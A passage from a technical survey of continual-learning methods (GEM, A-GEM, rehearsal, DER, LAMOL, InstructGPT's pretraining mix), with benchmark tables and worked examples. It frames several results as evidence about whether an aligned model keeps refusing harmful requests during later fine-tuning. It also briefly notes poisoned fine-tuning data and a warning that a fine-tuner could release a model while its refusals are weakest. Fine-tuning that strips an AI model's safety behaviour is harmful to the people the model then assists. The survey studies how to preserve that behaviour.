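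Forward transfer was large only for the rotated digits, where GEM averaged 66.5 points. A digit rotated slightly further is still recognisable, but learning one scrambling of the pixels does not help with another. On CIFAR-100, the output layer for a new task was untrained until that task began, so training on earlier tasks could hardly improve accuracy on it beforehand.

GEM's buffer held 5,120 examples, or 256 per task. That is about a tenth of the photographs and a quarter of the digits, which is a lot for a method meant to work with little memory. In a separate test on CIFAR-100 that varied the buffer size, GEM's accuracy rose from 48.7% with 200 stored examples (ten per task) to 57.9% with 1,280, 63.3% with 2,560 and 65.4% with 5,120. iCaRL's accuracy rose from 43.6% to 50.8% over the same range.

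Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also trained the network for several passes through each task of rotated digits before moving to the next. With plain fine-tuning, accuracy fell from 53% after one pass per task to 43% after five, because the extra training overwrote more of what the network had learned from earlier tasks. Accuracy rose from 86% to 89% with GEM and from 83% to 89% with joint training. GEM's lead over joint training after a single pass probably came from using its stored examples at every step, while joint training used each example once.

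The single-pass rule put EWC at a disadvantage. Chaudhry and colleagues later found that EWC improved substantially when a large network was trained for more passes, and that with one pass on CIFAR-100 it did about as well as plain fine-tuning. The table is fair evidence about learning from a stream of data, but weaker evidence about EWC in general.

### A-GEM: one constraint instead of many

GEM's main drawback is that every step needs a gradient for each past task, so training slows down as tasks accumulate. GEM took 77 seconds to train on the permuted digits and 135 on the rotated ones, compared with 11 for plain fine-tuning. Chaudhry and colleagues designed averaged GEM (A-GEM) to avoid most of this extra computation. It keeps the average loss over all past tasks from increasing, rather than the loss on each one.

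At each step, A-GEM draws a random batch from the whole buffer and computes a single reference gradient, g_ref. The problem becomes

minimise ½‖g − g̃‖² subject to ⟨g̃, g_ref⟩ ≥ 0

With one constraint, this has a solution that one can write down directly. If ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is not negative, g is already permitted and A-GEM uses it unchanged. Otherwise the nearest permitted point lies on the boundary, where the inner product is exactly zero, and the shortest way there runs along g_ref. So g̃ = g + αg_ref for some number α, and

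⟨g, g_ref⟩ + α⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩ = 0

Solving for α and substituting it gives the projection formula:

g̃ = g − (⟨g, g_ref⟩ / ⟨g_ref, g_ref⟩) g_ref

The formula removes the part of the new gradient that points against the old one and leaves the rest unchanged. *Gradient Episodic Memory with a Soft Constraint for Continual Learning* (2020) points out that the corrected gradient has an inner product of zero with g_ref. To a first approximation, a corrected step therefore does not change the loss on the batch.

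Chaudhry and colleagues used the first three of 20 tasks to choose settings such as the learning rate, then compared the methods on the other 17. Earlier researchers had usually tuned their methods by running through the whole sequence of tasks many times, which contradicts the idea of seeing the data only once.

| Method | Permuted digits | CIFAR-100 | Training time: digits | Training time: CIFAR-100 |
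|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 47.9% | 42.9% | 186 s | 105 s |
| GEM | 89.5% | 61.2% | 3,442 s | 5,238 s |
| A-GEM | 89.1% | 62.3% | 477 s | 449 s |
| Joint training | 95.3% | 68.3% | – | – |

A-GEM was about as accurate as GEM but needed much less computation and memory. Chaudhry and colleagues put the speed-up at about 100 times, but their own training times show a speed-up of about 7 times for the digits and 12 times for the photographs. The memory saving is easier to confirm. GEM has to store one gradient per task, each as large as the network itself, while A-GEM stores only two, a tenfold reduction with 20 tasks. For a language model with billions of weights, that reduction could determine whether the method is usable.

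A-GEM was faster partly because it had fewer corrections to make. As the number of tasks grew, GEM's updates violated a constraint at almost every step, while A-GEM's violation rate levelled off much lower. An even simpler variant, which applied only the constraint of one randomly chosen past task at each step, did worse than both, with 88.2% on the digits and 56.2% on CIFAR-100.

A-GEM was still less accurate than joint training, and the gap could be wide on harder data. On a sequence of tasks with photographs of 50 kinds of animal, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 30.3% for plain fine-tuning and 64.8% for joint training.

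### The projection in the two-weight model

The model from the first section has an old loss of ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² and a new loss of ½w₁². It starts at weights (2, 0), where the old loss is zero, and the step size is 0.1. With only one past task, GEM and A-GEM impose the same constraint.

The first step is the same as in joint training. The buffer gradient is zero at (2, 0), so the condition holds and the weights move to (1.8, 0), where the old loss is 0.02.

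At (1.8, 0) the new gradient is (1.8, 0) and the buffer gradient is (−0.2, −0.2). The inner product is −0.36, which violates the condition. The inner product of the buffer gradient with itself is 0.08, so the formula gives

g̃ = (1.8, 0) + 4.5 × (−0.2, −0.2) = (0.9, −0.9)

The next point is (1.71, 0.09). The two weights still add up to 1.8, so the old loss is still 0.02. Every later step also lowers w₁ by as much as it raises w₂, until training ends at (0, 1.8).

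| Method | Final weights | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| A-GEM | (0, 1.8) | 0.02 | 0 |
| Rehearsal | (0, 2) | 0 | 0 |

The projection prevents almost all of the forgetting, but it never reverses the forgetting caused by the first step. At every step, the buffer gradient shows which direction would bring the old loss back to zero, but A-GEM uses it only to cancel the harmful part of the new gradient. GEM can also reduce the old loss, through its constant γ. With γ = 0.5, the multiplier rises from 4.5 to 5, the update becomes (0.8, −1), and the weights move to (1.72, 0.1). They now add up to 1.82, and the old loss has fallen to 0.0162. Repeating this would gradually remove the error.

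Rehearsal ends at a better solution than A-GEM, but its loss on the old task rises to about 0.17 in the first eight steps before it starts to fall. This happens because the new task's gradient is at first much larger than the old task's. In this example, if the old task were refusing harmful requests and training stopped early, A-GEM would produce the safer model.

### What the condition does not cover

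The first step of the example already broke the original requirement that the old loss never exceed its earlier value. The inner product predicts only the part of the change in that loss that is proportional to the step size. Another part grows with the square of the step size and depends on how sharply the loss curves. At a minimum of the old loss, its gradient is zero, so every update passes the test and any increase in the loss comes from curvature. A network that has just finished learning a task is usually near such a minimum, so the test is least informative when the new task begins.

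Later checks do not correct this, because they compare each step with the old loss at that point rather than with its original value. The final damage therefore depends on the learning rate. With a step size of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the first update would take the weights to (1, 0), and A-GEM would then preserve an old loss of ½.

The effect is more serious if no setting of the weights suits both tasks. In the first section's example with one weight, the old loss is lowest at w = 1 and the new loss at w = −1. From w = 1, one step with a learning rate of 0.1 takes the weight to 0.8. The two gradients now point in opposite directions, so the projection removes the whole update and learning stops with the new loss at 1.62. Rehearsal would settle at the same point with a replay weight of λ = 9. With a learning rate of 0.5, A-GEM would stop at w = 0, where both losses are ½. Here the learning rate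 determines the trade-off between old and new behaviour, which λ sets explicitly in rehearsal.

Even a perfect check would protect only the examples in the buffer. Chaudhry and colleagues measured the worst forgetting on any single task, both on the stored examples and on test images. For GEM on CIFAR-100, accuracy on that measure fell by 5 percentage points on the stored examples and 14 on the test images. For A-GEM on the permuted digits, it fell by 0.8 and 13 points. By the end of training, A-GEM classified 99.3% of the stored digits correctly but only 89.1% of the test digits. Networks generally do better on examples that shaped their training, so some of that gap would exist without forgetting, but the forgetting figures compare each set with its own earlier accuracy.

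Choosing the stored examples more carefully may help. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato kept the last examples of each task. *SLE-FNO* (2026), which applies an A-GEM-style check to networks that model physical systems, instead groups the old data into clusters and picks examples that represent them.

A-GEM gives past tasks even weaker protection than GEM does, because it checks the new gradient only against the average of their gradients. Suppose the new gradient is (1, 0) and two past tasks have the gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 1). The average of the past gradients is (1, 1), and its inner product with the new gradient is 1, so A-GEM accepts the update. With a step size of 0.1, the first task's loss falls by about 0.3 and the second's rises by about 0.1. GEM would change the update to (0.5, 0.5), which keeps the second task's loss level, but the first task's loss would fall by only about 0.2 and the new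 task's loss would fall half as fast.

This difference showed up in the experiments. On the stored CIFAR-100 examples, the worst forgetting on any task was 15 points for A-GEM and 5 for GEM. The difference also matters for language models, where researchers later tested A-GEM as a way to preserve safety. If a buffer contains mostly ordinary requests and a few refusals, the average loss can fall while the model becomes less likely to refuse.

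*Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) notes that GEM's stricter rule adds another constraint with each new task, which may eventually leave too few permitted update directions for the network to learn anything new.

### Training on the buffer as well

A-GEM already computes the gradient on the buffer, so one could also train on the buffer. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, argue that GEM's main weakness is its objective, which includes only the new task. They cite earlier comparisons in which plain rehearsal consistently had better final accuracy than GEM and A-GEM. GEM also had larger temporary drops on old tasks when a new one began, although one would expect a constraint to prevent such drops, as it did in the two-weight model.

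Hess and colleagues therefore combined the two ideas by training on new and stored examples together and applying the projection to the combined gradient. They published their plan before running the experiments, which makes the disappointing result more credible. Adding A-GEM's projection to rehearsal made no significant difference on any of four benchmarks. Adding GEM's projection raised accuracy on rotated digits from 91.9% to 93.7%, but lowered it on one of the CIFAR-100 benchmarks from 48.6% to 23.9%.

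Adding A-GEM's projection to rehearsal increased training time only from 59 seconds to 62, while adding GEM's increased it to 252. But in some of the runs on photographs, A-GEM's projection had nothing to correct because the combined gradient never conflicted with the buffer gradient.

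## Small stored buffers become the standard to beat, 2019 to 2022

A network trained directly on a small buffer memorises the stored examples, as Lopez-Paz and Ranzato had said. But by 2019 several groups had found that this did much less harm than expected, and that plain rehearsal usually outperformed the methods designed to avoid memorisation.

### One stored example per class

*On Tiny Episodic Memories in Continual Learning* (Chaudhry, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2019) tested the simplest form of rehearsal. At every step, the network trains on ten new examples and ten random examples from the buffer, all with their correct labels. Rehearsal always follows the average of the new gradient and the buffer gradient, whereas A-GEM changes the new gradient only when the two conflict.

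The four benchmarks were permuted digits, CIFAR-100, miniImageNet (photographs in 100 classes) and a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird. The digits benchmark had a sequence of 20 tasks, and the others had 17 each. Each test used one pass through the data and a separate output layer for each task. The larger buffers in the table held 15 examples per class for the digits, 13 for CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet, and 10 for the birds.

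| Method | Permuted digits | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 53.5% | 40.6% | 34.7% | 55.7% |
| EWC | 63.1% | 41.2% | 37.7% | 55.0% |
| A-GEM, 1 example per class | 62.1% | 54.9% | 48.2% | 62.1% |
| Rehearsal, 1 example per class | 70.2% | 56.2% | 49.0% | 65.0% |
| A-GEM, larger buffer | 66.0% | 63.1% | 54.0% | 62.5% |
| Rehearsal, larger buffer | 79.8% | 68.5% | 61.3% | 76.5% |
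| Joint training | 83% | 68.3% | 62.4% | 65.6% |

Storing even one example per class raised accuracy by 9 to 17 percentage points over plain fine-tuning. With a buffer that small, rehearsal's lead over A-GEM on CIFAR-100 and miniImageNet was within the variation between runs, but with the larger buffers it was 5 to 14 points. Rehearsal was also faster than A-GEM, taking 116 seconds to train on CIFAR-100 compared with 230, while plain fine-tuning took 87.

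Chaudhry and colleagues used two tasks of rotated digits to study how a network could memorise its buffer and still recognise other images. After learning the first task, the network scored 85% on it. Further training on only the buffer, which held one image of each digit, lowered that score to 40%. The score was higher when training also included the second task's images, provided the two rotations were not too different. The researchers concluded that the new data act as a regulariser, keeping the network from fitting the ten buffered images too closely.

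This benefit depends on what the tasks have in common. When the rotation was so large that an upside-down 2 could be mistaken for a 5, training on the buffer and the new task together gave 30%, worse than training on the buffer alone but better than training on the new task alone. For an aligned model, the closest equivalent of the upside-down digits would be poisoned fine-tuning data, which contradict the old behaviour.

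### Reservoir sampling

A small buffer also needs a rule for choosing what to keep. Reservoir sampling maintains a random sample of everything seen so far, without knowing how long the stream of data will be. For a buffer with M slots, it works as follows:

1. Store the first M examples.
2. When the n-th example arrives, draw a random whole number from 1 to n.
3. If the number is M or less, put the new example in the slot with that number. Otherwise discard it.

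The new example enters the buffer with probability M/n. If each earlier example was in the buffer with probability M/(n − 1), it is still there with probability

M/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = M/n

Every example therefore has the same chance of being in the buffer, whether it came first or last. The rule can be applied without knowing where one task ends and the next begins.

A random sample can miss a class. With 85 slots and 85 equally common classes, about 31 classes would have no stored example at any given time. A ring buffer avoids this by reserving slots for each class and keeping its latest examples. In the CIFAR-100 experiment with one slot per class, the ring buffer reached 56.2% accuracy and reservoir sampling 53.1%. Reservoir sampling generally did better once the buffer had room for at least three examples per class. Chaudhry and colleagues suggested starting with reservoir sampling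 and switching to reserved slots when any class has only one stored example left.

The same weakness could matter for safety. If one in a hundred alignment examples is a refusal, a random buffer of 200 contains two refusals on average, and about 13% of such buffers contain none.

### Replay for agents that learn from rewards

Rolnick, Ahuja and colleagues (2018), in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning*, applied rehearsal to reinforcement learning, where a network chooses actions and learns from rewards. To test whether their tasks could coexist in one network, they first trained networks on three simulated tasks separately, simultaneously, and in turn in a repeating cycle. The scores below are averages over all of training.

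| Training | Exploring | Collecting objects | Finding keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| All tasks simultaneously | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| Tasks in turn, no replay | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
| Tasks in turn, CLEAR | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without cloning | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |

One network could learn all three tasks without loss, so the low scores in the third row came from the order of training and not from any conflict between the tasks. CLEAR, the method that Rolnick and colleagues introduced, recovered most of the difference. It trains on equal amounts of new and stored experience. It also stores the probabilities μ that the network gave each action at the time, and penalises the current probabilities π for moving away from them:

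cloning loss = Σ μ(a) log(μ(a)/π(a)), summed over the actions a

A similar penalty applies to the network's estimates of future reward. This is distillation from the network's own earlier outputs. Replay without it still reduced forgetting, but by less.

In a run of 900 million frames, a buffer of 5 million frames gave scores close to those from a buffer of 450 million, with slightly more forgetting. Training on stored experience alone prevented forgetting, but it lowered the third score to 13.39 and slowed learning of a task introduced late in the sequence. On a series of Atari games, CLEAR did slightly better than Progress & Compress, a more complicated method, and much better than EWC, even though both of those methods required information about when the task changed.

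Rolnick and colleagues also noted that their method would do harm if the right actions for a task changed, because the network would copy the old actions when it needed to forget selectively. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) points out more generally that rehearsal protects only what the stored or generated experience preserves from earlier learning.

### Meta-experience replay

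GEM corrects conflicts between gradients as they occur. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, tried to make conflicts less common in the first place. For two examples i and j with losses Lᵢ and Lⱼ and gradients gᵢ and gⱼ, they wanted to minimise

Lᵢ + Lⱼ − α ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩

The last term rewards weights at which the two gradients agree, so that learning one example also helps with the other. If this agreement extends to examples the network has not yet seen, future training should cause less forgetting.

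Minimising this expression directly requires second derivatives, which are expensive to compute. Meta-experience replay (MER) avoids them by training on single examples one after another, mixing the current example with stored ones. A step on example i slightly changes the gradient that example j gives next, to about

gⱼ − αHⱼgᵢ

where Hⱼ describes the curvature of the loss on j. Averaged over both orders of the two examples, the extra term is −α/2 times the gradient of ⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩. Moving downhill along it therefore increases the agreement. After a series of such steps, MER moves the weights only part of the way from where they started to where they ended.

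MER's advantage over GEM grew as the buffer shrank. On rotated digits, MER scored 89.6% and GEM 87.6% with 5,120 stored examples, but with 200, MER scored 77.4% and GEM 67.4%. On permuted digits with 200 examples, MER scored 73.5%, while GEM's 55.4% was no better than using no buffer. MER also changed the gradients as intended. On permuted digits, the average inner product between the gradients of new and past examples was −0.57 with plain rehearsal and +0.04 with MER.

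Riemer and colleagues found that their versions of plain rehearsal already outperformed GEM, but the two methods performed about equally well with the same kind of buffer. Some of rehearsal's apparent advantage in these experiments therefore came from its reservoir sampling, since GEM kept only the most recent examples.

MER's main drawback was its running time. In the CIFAR-100 experiments by Chaudhry and colleagues, it took 755 seconds, more than six times as long as rehearsal, and it was less accurate than rehearsal when the buffer held one example per class. It did slightly better than rehearsal on permuted digits with the larger buffer.

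### GDumb and the case for training on the buffer alone

In 2020, Prabhu and colleagues proposed a baseline called GDumb, short for Greedy Sampler and Dumb Learner. *FETCH* (2024) explains that GDumb fills a buffer from the stream and keeps the classes balanced. When the buffer is full, it makes room for a new class by removing examples from the largest class. After each task, it trains a network from scratch on only the buffer.

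GDumb makes no attempt to prevent forgetting, because it discards the old network each time it trains a new one. It still outperformed many continual learning methods. According to *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024), GDumb's central claim is that a network trained only on the latest buffer can perform as well as those methods. If so, the elaborate methods gained little from the examples they trained on but did not store.

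Verwimp, De Lange and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Rehearsal revealed*, questioned whether GDumb is a continual learner, since nothing it learns on one task helps with the next. This objection does not excuse the methods GDumb outperformed, because a method that builds on earlier learning ought to do better than one that starts again from a few hundred images. *Smaller Is Better* (2021) used GDumb in its experiments because GDumb isolates the effect of the stored data.

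GDumb's success does not transfer directly to language models, because a few thousand stored conversations could not replace pretraining on trillions of tokens. But researchers could run a similar comparison by training the pretrained model once on the buffer and the new task, then comparing it with an aligned model fine-tuned on the new task with rehearsal from the same buffer.

### Dark experience replay

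A stored label records only the correct answer. Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a logit of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and −2 for "lorry", which correspond to probabilities of about 88%, 12% and 0.1%. The logits show that this cat looks somewhat like a dog and nothing like a lorry, so storing them with the photograph keeps information about all three classes.

Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, used this idea in dark experience replay (DER). If z is the list of logits stored with an example x, and h(x) is the list that the network produces now, DER minimises

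new loss + α · E‖z − h(x)‖²

where E is the average over examples drawn from the buffer. DER++ adds the ordinary loss ℓ on the correct answers y:

new loss + α · E‖z − h(x)‖² + β · E[ℓ(y, h(x))]

Setting both α and β to 0.5 gave stable results. Buzzega and colleagues matched logits instead of probabilities because converting logits to probabilities loses information. Both methods fill the buffer by reservoir sampling and save each example's logits when they store it. They don't need a copy of the old network or a signal that a task has ended. However, logits saved just after a sudden change in the data may be poor, so DER++ also uses the correct answers.

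The loss on a stored label keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in that label, so repeated training pushes its confidence on the stored examples towards 100%. The loss on stored logits is zero once the network's logits match them. This difference probably helps to explain why DER and DER++ produced less overconfident networks than plain rehearsal.

The main experiment divided CIFAR-10 into five pairs of classes and trained for 50 passes on each pair. At the end, the network had to choose among all ten classes, which is called class-incremental learning. The last column shows the easier task-incremental version, in which the network is given the pair each image belongs to. Plain fine-tuning and joint training use no buffer, so they have one figure for each setting.

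| Method | 200 stored | 500 stored | 5,120 stored | Pair known, 200 stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 19.6% | – | – | 61.0% |
| A-GEM | 20.0% | 22.7% | 22.0% | 83.9% |
| GEM | 25.5% | 26.2% | 25.3% | 90.4% |
| Rehearsal | 44.8% | 57.7% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| DER | 61.9% | 70.5% | 83.8% | 91.4% |
| DER++ | 64.9% | 72.7% | 85.2% | 91.9% |
| Joint training | 92.2% | – | – | 98.3% |

A network that recognises only the last two classes scores at most 20%, so A-GEM protected almost nothing when the network had to choose among all ten. Stored logits helped most with small buffers. DER's lead over rehearsal fell from 17 points with 200 stored examples to about 1 with 5,120. When the network was given the pair and only had to choose between those two classes, logits made little difference, and rehearsal was slightly ahead with 5,120 examples. This fits the explanation, because information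 about how a cat resembles a lorry is of little use if the network never has to choose between them.

To test more directly whether logits carry more information, Buzzega and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on the saved buffers. Networks trained on DER's buffer were more accurate than those trained on the rehearsal buffer, especially when the buffers were small. DER's original networks were also less affected by random changes to their weights, which may have made them less vulnerable to later training.

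Despite these gains, small buffers still fell far short of joint training on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With 200 stored examples, rehearsal reached 8.5% accuracy, DER 11.9% and DER++ 11.0%, while joint training reached 60%. Stored logits also preserve the old network's mistakes, which in an aligned model would include any over-refusal.

### Overfitting to the buffer

Verwimp and colleagues investigated how memorising the buffer affects a network. They treated the loss as a landscape in which each setting of the weights is a location and the loss is its height. Training on the first task ends in a valley. Plain fine-tuning on the second task moves the weights out of that valley, while rehearsal keeps them inside it. The first task's loss rose steadily along the straight line between the weights before and after rehearsal, with no ridge in between.

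Rehearsal stops near the edge of the valley of low loss, because the new task keeps pulling the weights outward until the rising loss on the stored examples balances the pull. Only the buffer provides information about where this edge is, and a few examples give a poor estimate. On miniImageNet, the weights ended where the loss was almost zero on the stored examples but had risen sharply on test images from the same task. The problem worsened as more tasks followed.

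After each task, Verwimp and colleagues trained for up to 20 more steps on the buffer alone, to move the weights back from the edge. On MNIST with 100 stored examples, this raised accuracy from 72.9% to 82.3%. With 1,000 examples the gain was only 1.6 points, and on CIFAR-10 it was about one point or less at every buffer size. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) mentions a related method that reviews the stored examples once before the final test.

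These results qualify Chaudhry and colleagues' reassuring conclusion. New data from a similar task may help the network generalise beyond its buffer, but a dissimilar task moves the weights towards the edge, where the buffer is least reliable.

### The stability gap

Researchers usually tested a model on old tasks only after it had finished training on a new one. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested models after every training step. They found that performance on old tasks often dropped sharply when a new task began and then partly recovered, a pattern they named the stability gap.

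On miniImageNet, a network trained with rehearsal finished with an average accuracy of 32.9% over all tasks, but its lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged only 0.5%. Testing every 1,000 steps missed part of this drop and gave an average minimum of 3.6%. Accuracy dropped further when tasks were less similar. When digits were rotated by a further 10 degrees for each task, the average minimum was 94.3%, compared with 69.2% for 80 degrees. Final average accuracy was only 6.6 points lower with the larger rotation.

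The two-weight model from the first section shows the cause. Rehearsal starts at (2, 0), again with a step size of 0.1 and equal weight on both losses. The gradient of the old loss is zero there, so the new task alone determines the first step. At the second step, the old loss's gradient is still much smaller than the new one's, and the old loss rises from 0.02 to about 0.058.

| Step | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Old loss | New loss |
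|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | (1.8, 0) | 0.020 | 1.62 |
| 2 | (1.64, 0.02) | 0.058 | 1.34 |
| 8 | (1.11, 0.32) | 0.166 | 0.61 |
| 39 | (0.32, 1.49) | 0.019 | 0.05 |

The old loss peaks at the eighth step and takes about 31 more steps to fall back below its value after the first step. It eventually returns to zero, so a test at the end of training would find no forgetting. A larger replay weight cannot prevent the damage from the first step, because the replay gradient it multiplies is zero at that point.

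De Lange and colleagues measured the same pattern in real networks. The gradient from the buffer was close to zero when a new task began and grew only after performance on old tasks had started to fall. Rehearsal therefore works partly by relearning what the network has just lost. EWC and Learning without Forgetting also showed the gap because their penalties are zero until the network changes. GEM had a larger gap than rehearsal on MNIST, and the explanation did not fully account for this. CLEAR had shown little or no drop when tasks switched, but Rolnick and colleagues had not measured accuracy after every step.

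De Lange and colleagues warned that someone who controls the training data could exploit these drops. A company that fine-tunes an aligned model and stops early could release it while its old behaviour is at its weakest.

### Expectations by 2022

These experiments supported several expectations about rehearsal, though nearly all the evidence came from image classifiers:

1. Small buffers prevent much of the forgetting, and larger ones prevent more. If this holds for aligned models, a few hundred safety examples should bring the ASR well below its level after plain fine-tuning.
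2. Training on the buffer works better than using it only to restrict updates. A-GEM should therefore protect refusals less well than plain rehearsal with the same buffer.
3. Stored logits help more than labels when the buffer is small and the possible answers compete with one another. DER should have its largest advantage over rehearsal with few safety examples.
4. Success on the buffer overstates success elsewhere. A model may still refuse every stored harmful request but answer new ones, especially of kinds that the buffer lacks.
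5. Old behaviour is weakest soon after new training begins. Safety tests during fine-tuning should reveal an early rise in ASR that a test at the end would miss.

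## Replay reaches language models and instruction following, 2019 to 2024

Generative replay had worked poorly on natural photographs, but by 2019 pretrained language models could write fluent paragraphs. The same network could therefore learn the tasks and generate the artificial examples for replay.

### LAMOL: one model as generator and solver

Deep generative replay had used one network to produce examples and another to solve the tasks. In *LAMOL*, Sun, Ho and Lee (2019) used the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model for both. They rewrote every task as question answering, so each example had a context, a question and an answer. In classifying film reviews, for example, the context is the review, the question is whether it is negative or positive, and the answer is one word.

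The model trains on every example in two formats:

- In the question-answering format, it reads the context and the question, and the loss covers only the answer.
- In the language-modelling format, it sees only a special generation marker, and the loss covers the context, the question and the answer.

The total loss is

L = L_QA + λ L_LM

with λ = 0.25. After this training, the generation marker alone prompts the model to write a complete example. When a new task with N examples arrives, LAMOL works as follows:

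1. The model writes γN pseudo-examples, drawing each token from the 20 most likely ones. The number γ is the sampling ratio.
2. The program discards any pseudo-example that doesn't contain exactly one answer marker. This removes only 0.5% to 1% of them.
3. The model trains on the new examples and the pseudo-examples together, in both formats.

If all tasks share one generation marker, a fixed replay ratio leaves less and less data from the oldest tasks, as in deep generative replay. With γ = 0.01, the first task supplies only about 0.01% of the training data during the third. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried a separate marker for each task, which lets the model generate the same number of pseudo-examples for every earlier task. *RVAE-LAMOL* (2022) gives this number as γN/(t − 1) when task t begins.

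The smaller experiment used three tasks: judging film reviews, working out who did what in a sentence, and tracking a customer's wishes in a conversation about restaurants. The larger one added answering questions about Wikipedia passages and translating questions into database queries. The table shows average scores out of 100 after the last task, with separate markers for LAMOL.

| Method | Three tasks, mean of six orders | Five tasks, largest dataset first | Five tasks, smallest dataset first |
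|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 39.3 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| GEM, 5% real examples | 42.8 | – | – |
| LAMOL, γ = 0.05 | 76.0 | 71.5 | 75.3 |
| LAMOL, γ = 0.2 | 79.5 | 74.3 | 76.9 |
| Rehearsal, 5% real examples | 79.4 | 74.5 | 75.9 |
| Rehearsal, 20% real examples | 81.0 | 76.0 | 78.2 |
| Joint training | 81.5 | 76.6 | 76.6 |

Replay prevented most of the forgetting even at 5%. The extra language-modelling loss does not explain this, because LAMOL without any pseudo-examples scored only 42.9 on the three tasks. GEM did little better than plain fine-tuning, although it had about as many real examples as the 5% rehearsal run. This agrees with the image experiments, in which training on a buffer worked better than using it to restrict updates.

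*An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* treats rehearsal with real examples as a strict upper limit for methods like LAMOL. The table supports this for equal amounts of replay, but replaying 20% generated examples outperformed replaying 5% real ones when the smallest dataset came first. Task order also changes how much replay a given ratio provides. The restaurant dataset has 2,536 examples, so when it comes last, γ = 0.2 gives about 127 pseudo-examples for each of the four earlier tasks. When the Wikipedia questions come last, with 87,599 examples, the same ratio gives about 4,380 each.

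Some pseudo-examples belonged to the wrong task, as when the marker for database queries produced a film review. *RVAE-LAMOL* attributes the remaining gap between LAMOL and joint training to this loose connection between marker and task. Other pseudo-examples were well formed but false, such as a history passage that put Gaddafi's regime in the 1850s. Training on false passages can still give a model practice in answering questions from a text, but it is a bad way to preserve facts.

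### The pretraining mix in InstructGPT

Rehearsal entered alignment work as a way to protect a model's general abilities from alignment training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI used it for this in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Later safety research used it for the opposite purpose.

Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations by human contractors and trained a reward model on the contractors' rankings of answers. They then used reinforcement learning on about 31,000 customer prompts to produce the InstructGPT models. People preferred these models' answers, but performance fell on several public tests, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the likely continuation of a passage (HellaSwag) and translation from French. They called this loss an "alignment tax" and wanted to avoid it because it gives people a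 reason to use more capable but unaligned models.

Their remedy was to keep training on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The model π maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ E[log π(x′)]

The first average is over customers' prompts x and the model's own answers y, and r is the reward model's score. The term with β penalises the model for moving away from π₀, the supervised model where reinforcement learning began. The added last term averages over passages x′ from GPT-3's pretraining data and rises when the model gives those passages a higher probability. This is ordinary rehearsal with weight γ, which is unrelated to LAMOL's sampling ratio.

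Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every answer generated in reinforcement learning, or about two million in all. They had also mixed 10% pretraining data into the supervised stage. The added term reduced the drops in performance on all the affected tests. The model overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lagged behind it on DROP, SQuAD and translation. The contractors liked the answers about as much as before.

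A simpler option was to increase β, which keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, a hundred times its usual value, on their smallest model, which has 1.3 billion weights. The reward fell substantially, and performance on SQuAD and DROP still did not recover, whereas a γ of 20 or more restored it. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on customers' prompts, which contain little information about how the model reads a SQuAD passage. Learning without Forgetting had the same weakness because it relied on the new task's inputs.

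Rehearsing pretraining web text lowered the share of true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common myths. Ouyang and colleagues found this drop at all three model sizes and with all three kinds of prompt they tried. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the share fell from 54.6% to 29.7% for the smallest model and from 75.5% to 71.2% for the largest. Web pages repeat many of these myths, so the rehearsal probably preserved some of the behaviour that alignment was meant to correct.

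InstructGPT's training mixed in pretraining data to preserve older abilities while the model learned alignment. Its success therefore does not show that rehearsal can protect refusals when an aligned model learns a new task. OpenAI also had GPT-3's pretraining data, while people who fine-tune a released model often lack access to the data used to align it.

### Eight new tasks for T0

*Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2022) came closer to the later problem because its model, T0, could already follow instructions when the new training began. Researchers had made T0 by fine-tuning the pretrained model T5 on 50 datasets, with every task phrased as an instruction. T0 could also handle some kinds of task that were missing from those datasets, an ability that was measured on 12 further datasets.

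The new tasks arrived in this order:

1. simplifying a text
2. writing a headline that contains a given word, sometimes at the beginning or end
3. writing a haiku
4. answering questions about COVID-19 from memory
5. writing a question that a given text answers
6. replying sympathetically in a conversation
7. explaining how two sentences are related
8. writing a tweet in the style of a particular person

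In preliminary runs with one new task at a time, Scialom and colleagues rehearsed 0%, 0.25% or 1% of the old training data. Without rehearsal, performance on the 12 held-out datasets collapsed. With 0.25% it was almost stable, and with 1% it did not change noticeably. The amount of rehearsal did not affect how well the model learned the new task.

They then trained on all eight tasks in sequence with 1% rehearsal. These are some of the scores for the model with 11 billion weights, where a higher score is better:

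| Test | Before | Just after learning the task | After all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 original datasets | 54.2 | – | 53.7 |
| 12 held-out datasets, never rehearsed | 65.6 | – | 64.4 |
| Headlines: word in the right place | 35.9 | 86.9 | 85.5 |
| Haiku | 31.6 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
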